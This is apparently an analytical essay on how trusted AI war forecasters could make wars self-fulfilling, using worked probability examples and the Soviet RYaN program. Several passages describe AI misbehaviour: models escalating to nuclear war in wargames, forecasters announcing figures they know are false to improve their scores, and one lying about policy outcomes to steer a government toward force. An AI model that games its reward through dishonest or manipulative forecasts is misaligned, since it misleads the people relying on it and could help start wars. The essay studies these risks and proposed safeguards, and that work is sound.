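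One of Payne's scenarios comes close to testing a self-fulfilling prophecy. Players were told that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Both sides seem to have received this briefing, so each would have been warned of an attack the other had not planned. In one game, GPT-5.2 issued three "final" warnings while stepping up its own nuclear attacks. Gemini took the warnings as cover for a larger strike and launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In another game, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini then backed down, although Claude later escalated and won. With so few games, chance could explain the difference between these two.

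## How an influential AI forecaster could make war likelier

If governments trusted an AI system to forecast war, a forecast that war was likely might lead them to arm, mobilize or strike first, and so help cause the war. This is an inference from how states react to fear of attack and from theories of prediction. Research on AI forecasters supports it with mathematics, simulations and hypothetical examples, but documents no case of an AI forecast contributing to a real war.

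The closest precedent is RYaN, the KGB-led project to detect a Western first strike. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) urged the Pentagon to remember RYaN while adopting AI. It argued that the superpowers came near to accidental nuclear war in 1983 largely because the Soviet Union relied on software that made predictions from false assumptions. This claim goes beyond the evidence on 1983, but RYaN still helps show what would make a forecaster dangerous.

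### When a forecast changes the odds

Preparing for a war can change how likely it is, because governments react to one another's moves. Carrying an umbrella, by contrast, does not stop the rain, as Brenner (2026) points out in *Myth of the AI Oracle*. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence what they predict, which they called performative. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when police patrol the places where a model predicts crime and deter it.

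The response curve gives the probability of war that results from each probability a forecaster might announce. Suppose the chance of war is 5 per cent if the forecaster announces 20 per cent or less, and 80 per cent if it announces 60 per cent or more. Between those points the chance rises in a straight line, so an announced probability of x results in a chance of 0.05 + 1.875(x − 0.2).

A forecast is self-consistent if the announced probability equals the probability that results from announcing it. Here, forecasts of 5 and 80 per cent are self-consistent. So is a forecast of about 37 per cent, because x = 0.05 + 1.875(x − 0.2) when x is about 0.371.

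Now suppose the forecaster starts with some other figure, sees how governments react, and announces the new chance of war. They react again, and it revises again:

| Revision | Starting at 40% | Starting at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42.5% | 33.1% |
| Second | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| Third | 56.0% | 23.0% |
| Fourth | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Fifth | 80% | 5% |

The two starting forecasts differ by only 5 percentage points, well within the error of any forecast of war between major powers, yet one leads to probable war and the other to probable peace. The forecast of 37 per cent is unstable because any small departure from it nearly doubles with each revision.

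The example depends on the steep middle of the curve, where each extra percentage point in the forecast adds almost two points to the risk. If the risk started at 5 per cent and each point in the forecast added only 0.3 of a point, the only self-consistent forecast would be about 7 per cent, and every other forecast would move towards it. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable model if its influence on the data is small enough and the rule for penalizing errors meets some technical conditions.

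Nobody has measured a response curve for war. The curve could plausibly have a steep stretch if many leaders would act at about the same level of fear, such as the threshold of 0.4 in the game of surprise attack. It will be gentler if leaders' thresholds vary widely.

More hopefully, Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the data contain a stable signal, suitably constrained retraining converges towards the direction of that signal, however strong the model's influence is. If this carried over to war, a forecaster might learn which rivalries were most dangerous but still misjudge how dangerous they were, and an exaggerated estimate is enough to start an arms race.

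### Why accuracy cannot choose

All three self-consistent forecasts in the example are accurate. If the forecaster announced 80 per cent in 100 such crises, about 80 would end in war, and anyone checking its record would find it well calibrated. It would be just as well calibrated if it announced 5 per cent, because about five would then end in war.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example that recalls Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent.

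A reward for accuracy can still favour one forecast over another, because common scoring rules give better scores when the outcome is more certain. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected scores are about 0.05 for the 5 per cent forecast, 0.23 for the 37 per cent forecast and 0.16 for the 80 per cent forecast. A forecaster optimising its score would therefore choose the 5 per cent forecast. But if war were 98 per cent likely at the top of the curve, the expected score there would be about 0.02, and the forecaster would choose the 98 per cent forecast instead.

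Such a forecaster may also score best by announcing a figure it knows to be wrong. Suppose the chance of war is 40 per cent plus half of the announced figure. The only self-consistent forecast is 80 per cent, with an expected score of 0.16. Announcing 100 per cent raises the true chance to 90 per cent and improves the expected score to 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a better scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a self-consistent one as desired. However, this works only for questions with two outcomes, so it could not cover a question that distinguished peace, a limited war and a nuclear war.

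It is unclear whether real systems would behave this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a language model's forecasts never influenced the past events in its training data, so training neither encourages the model to account for its own influence nor discourages it from doing so. A forecaster can still cause harm without seeking influence, because honest revision alone raised the figure in the example from 40 to 80 per cent.

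People may also fulfil a forecast that none of them wants to come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of investors who want a share price to rise but each do better by selling once they hear it will fall. A government that hears a forecast of war is in a similar position if being unprepared would be disastrous.

### What would strengthen the loop

Suppose leaders on both sides trust the forecast only partly, giving it some weight and the rest to their own calm estimate of 5 per cent. In the example, if the forecast gets less than about 73 per cent of the weight, a forecast of 80 per cent is no longer self-consistent, and repeated revision always leads back to 5 per cent. A good record would raise that weight, even if the forecaster had earned the record by predicting elections or civil wars. Its record would also improve each time its forecast of war helped to cause one.

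The Soviets placed some of this trust in RYaN without good grounds, since the KGB had no nuclear attacks on which to test its model. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which found that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare. But the review also quotes a 1987 American intelligence estimate that the top leaders as a whole did not consider a surprise attack in peacetime a serious prospect. The KGB may therefore have trusted the model more than the Politburo did.

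**Shared models.** If rivals consult the same system, or systems that reach similar answers, each can guess which forecast the other has seen. The forecast then works like a public warning, which raises the risk of war much more than a warning to only one side. East German officers collected reports for RYaN, but no Western government was reading its scores, so they did not act as a public warning.

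A leak can make a secret forecast public, and the rival then also learns that the other side expects war. The KGB kept the scores from RYaN, its program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, secret. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, told the British about the program. This revealed Soviet fear, which can make a rival more careful as well as more alarmed.

**Speed.** The climb from 40 to 80 per cent took five revisions. Diplomats would have five months to ask what was happening if the forecaster made one revision a month, but only five hours if it made one an hour. Armies cannot move that fast, but leaders can issue alerts and threats. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list shorter decision times among the factors common to several of their routes to catastrophe, but they also think AI tools for managing crises could offset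 some of the pressure.

RYaN was slow by comparison, with reports every two weeks and results every month. It was also slow to adjust when relations with the United States improved. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer found in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that its routines continued into 1989, long after that improvement.

**Counting reactions as evidence.** Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that B plans to attack at 10 per cent, and A goes on alert. B then mobilizes. If the forecaster treats mobilization as three times as likely if B plans to attack as if it doesn't, its estimate rises to 25 per cent. After two more rounds of preparation by A and response by B, the estimate rises to 50 per cent and then 75. But if B would have responded the same way out of fear, its responses are not evidence of a plan to attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 10 per cent.

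RYaN had a version of this fault inside the Soviet government, where KGB headquarters asked for alarming reports and then treated them as signs of danger. A 1988 American estimate quoted by the Board suggested that the computer model's results might themselves have made headquarters see the threat as urgent. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke to his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis.

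### Reasons the loop might not start

An AI forecast can frighten a leader into a war only if the leader takes it seriously. Leaders often ignore forecasts. Stalin dismissed dozens of warnings in 1941, and Zelensky played down American ones in 2022. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that leaders who don't recognize AI's limits will rely on it too much in a crisis. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer Says, "War"*, point to a widespread tendency to see the latest AI systems as increasingly human, and expect this tendency to affect how governments use them when deciding on war.

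Forecasters can also lose trust by being wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, describes research in which inaccurate predictions weaken a model's later influence. This effect would limit the influence of a forecaster whose warnings proved false, as RYaN's eventually did, but would do little to limit that of a forecaster whose predictions came true because people believed them.

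Better information may also calm governments. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgment, and might help monitor arms control agreements. During the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, Li and colleagues repeatedly asked language models whether it would become global. The models did not default to predicting a global war, and came to describe a regional one with worldwide economic effects.

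The worked example supports this objection too. If two frightened governments each put the chance of war at 45 per cent, and a forecaster they both trust puts it at 15 per cent, the risk falls to 5 per cent. A trusted forecaster is therefore dangerous mainly when its first estimate is too high. It might well be more accurate than generals like those who predicted war for years before 1914. But leaders who already suspect their rival may pay more attention to a frightening forecast than to a reassuring one.

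A warning can also deter an attack or lead the threatened state to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an AI about future risks want its forecasts to be self-defeating. When forecasts work this way, the response curve slopes downwards. Suppose the chance of war is 60 per cent if the announced figure is 20 per cent or less, 5 per cent if the announced figure is 60 per cent or more, and falls in a straight line between those points. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the threatened state prepares and the risk falls to 5 per cent.

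This success could still cause trouble if the developers cared only about accuracy. They would see that peace had usually followed a forecast of 60 per cent, and would lower the forecast to 5 per cent. The threatened state would then relax, the risk would return to 60 per cent, and the forecasts would keep swinging between 5 and 60 per cent. The only self-consistent forecast, again about 37 per cent, would leave a much larger risk of war than the inaccurate warning of 60 per cent did.

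Governments also have many other sources of information, including spies, satellites and diplomats. Brenner expects AI systems to compete inside and between governments, and thinks they are unlikely to agree. Disagreement would weaken any one system's influence, but this would be less of a safeguard if the systems drew on the same reports, or if a crisis moved too fast for officials to compare their forecasts.

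### Forecasts for each policy

A forecaster could give a separate probability of war for each policy a government might choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that a forecast affects events through the choices of its readers, so the feedback is removed if each forecast assumes a particular choice. The government could also compare these forecasts to see whether mobilizing would make war more likely, which it could not learn from a single probability.

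However, these forecasts can give the forecaster a reason to lie. Suppose talks would leave a 50 per cent chance of war and a show of force would leave a 75 per cent chance. War is easier to predict after a show of force, so the forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.19 if the government chooses force and 0.25 if it chooses talks (lower is better). The forecaster could therefore improve its score by falsely claiming that talks would lead to war 80 per cent of the time, so that the government chooses force. Nobody would discover the lie, because the talks would never take place. Hudson uses an example with the same probabilities but a different scoring rule.

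Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If a show of force makes the outcome easier to predict, all of them become more accurate by the same amount, so no one's score improves. Hudson proves that the government can then identify the policy it prefers, and shows that the method works in a simple simulation. But the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a crisis between nuclear powers none of them would, and a mistake they all shared would not lower their scores.

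A forecast that gives a probability of war for each policy government A might choose can still frighten government B if B learns of it. Giving a probability for each combination of A's and B's choices would remove that feedback, but if each side had ten options, the forecaster would need 100 probabilities, and events would test only one of them.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system that would have no reason to manipulate its readers:

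1. The system writes its forecast.
2. Occasionally, at random, it hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic judge later compares the forecast with what happened and rewards the system for accuracy.
3. The rest of the time people read the forecast, but the system gets no reward.

Since the system earns rewards only for forecasts that nobody has read, it gains nothing by influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small version that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors could see a prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would otherwise have earned 6 and investors saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. The system's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

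Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast of what would happen without any forecast "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it. In the paper's worked example, if the chance of war without a forecast were 45 per cent, publishing that figure would raise it to about 52 per cent. The design prevents the forecaster from deliberately manipulating people, but a forecast made without that intent can still frighten them.

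It would also be hard to train the system to forecast war. If one forecast in 20 stayed hidden, and one in 1,000 concerned a crisis that led to war, the system would learn from a war only once in every 20,000 forecasts. Governments would have to go without a forecast in some real crises. They couldn't ask another system instead because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, the first system might then predict a world influenced by the second.

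*Conditioning Predictive Models* is generally pessimistic about this approach for similar reasons. People seldom ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model told to assume that they did might infer that something very strange had happened, such as a hostile AI takeover. Other AI systems might also predict what the hidden forecast would have been and act on it. The paper concludes that developers would probably have to ask about a world with no powerful AI at all. Forecasts for such a world would be a poor guide to a crisis in which both governments were using AI.

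### Independent or disinterested forecasters

Several independent forecasters could catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each of three forecasters has a 20 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a crisis, and a government acts only if all three raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the government will act on a false alarm 0.8 per cent of the time. But if half of each forecaster's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as the same convincing fake video, it will do so about 10 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement also makes the government more likely to miss a real attack.

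Even fully independent forecasters could not settle which self-consistent forecast to announce. Three forecasters that understood the response curve perfectly could all announce 80 per cent and be right.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its published forecasts. Such training would not favour forecasts that provoke a war, even if war were easier to predict than peace. But the paper's safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse the forecasts, and an honest estimate of a 40 per cent chance of war could still set off reactions that raise the chance to 80 per cent.

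Heitzig suggests announcing a range, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves the forecaster no discretion. If the chance of war rises smoothly with the announced forecast, and a range provokes no stronger reaction than the figures inside it would, the range runs from the chance of war with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated revision would reach. In the worked example, a starting chance of 36 per cent gives a range of 5 to 36 per cent, while a starting chance of 38 per cent gives 38 to 80 per cent. A tiny error in estimating the starting chance could therefore turn a mostly reassuring range into an alarming one. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast, but here it would give a range of 5 to 80 per cent, which would be of very little use to a government.

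A forecaster could instead announce whichever self-consistent forecast carried the lowest risk of harm. Heitzig reports that Bengio's group offers this as one of several criteria. In the example, the forecaster would announce 5 per cent and be right. This is the most attractive option if the response curve is known, but the curve would have to be estimated from very few crises. If a rival has already decided to attack, no low forecast is self-consistent, and a forecaster that wrongly announced one would leave its government as unprepared as Stalin's was in 1941.
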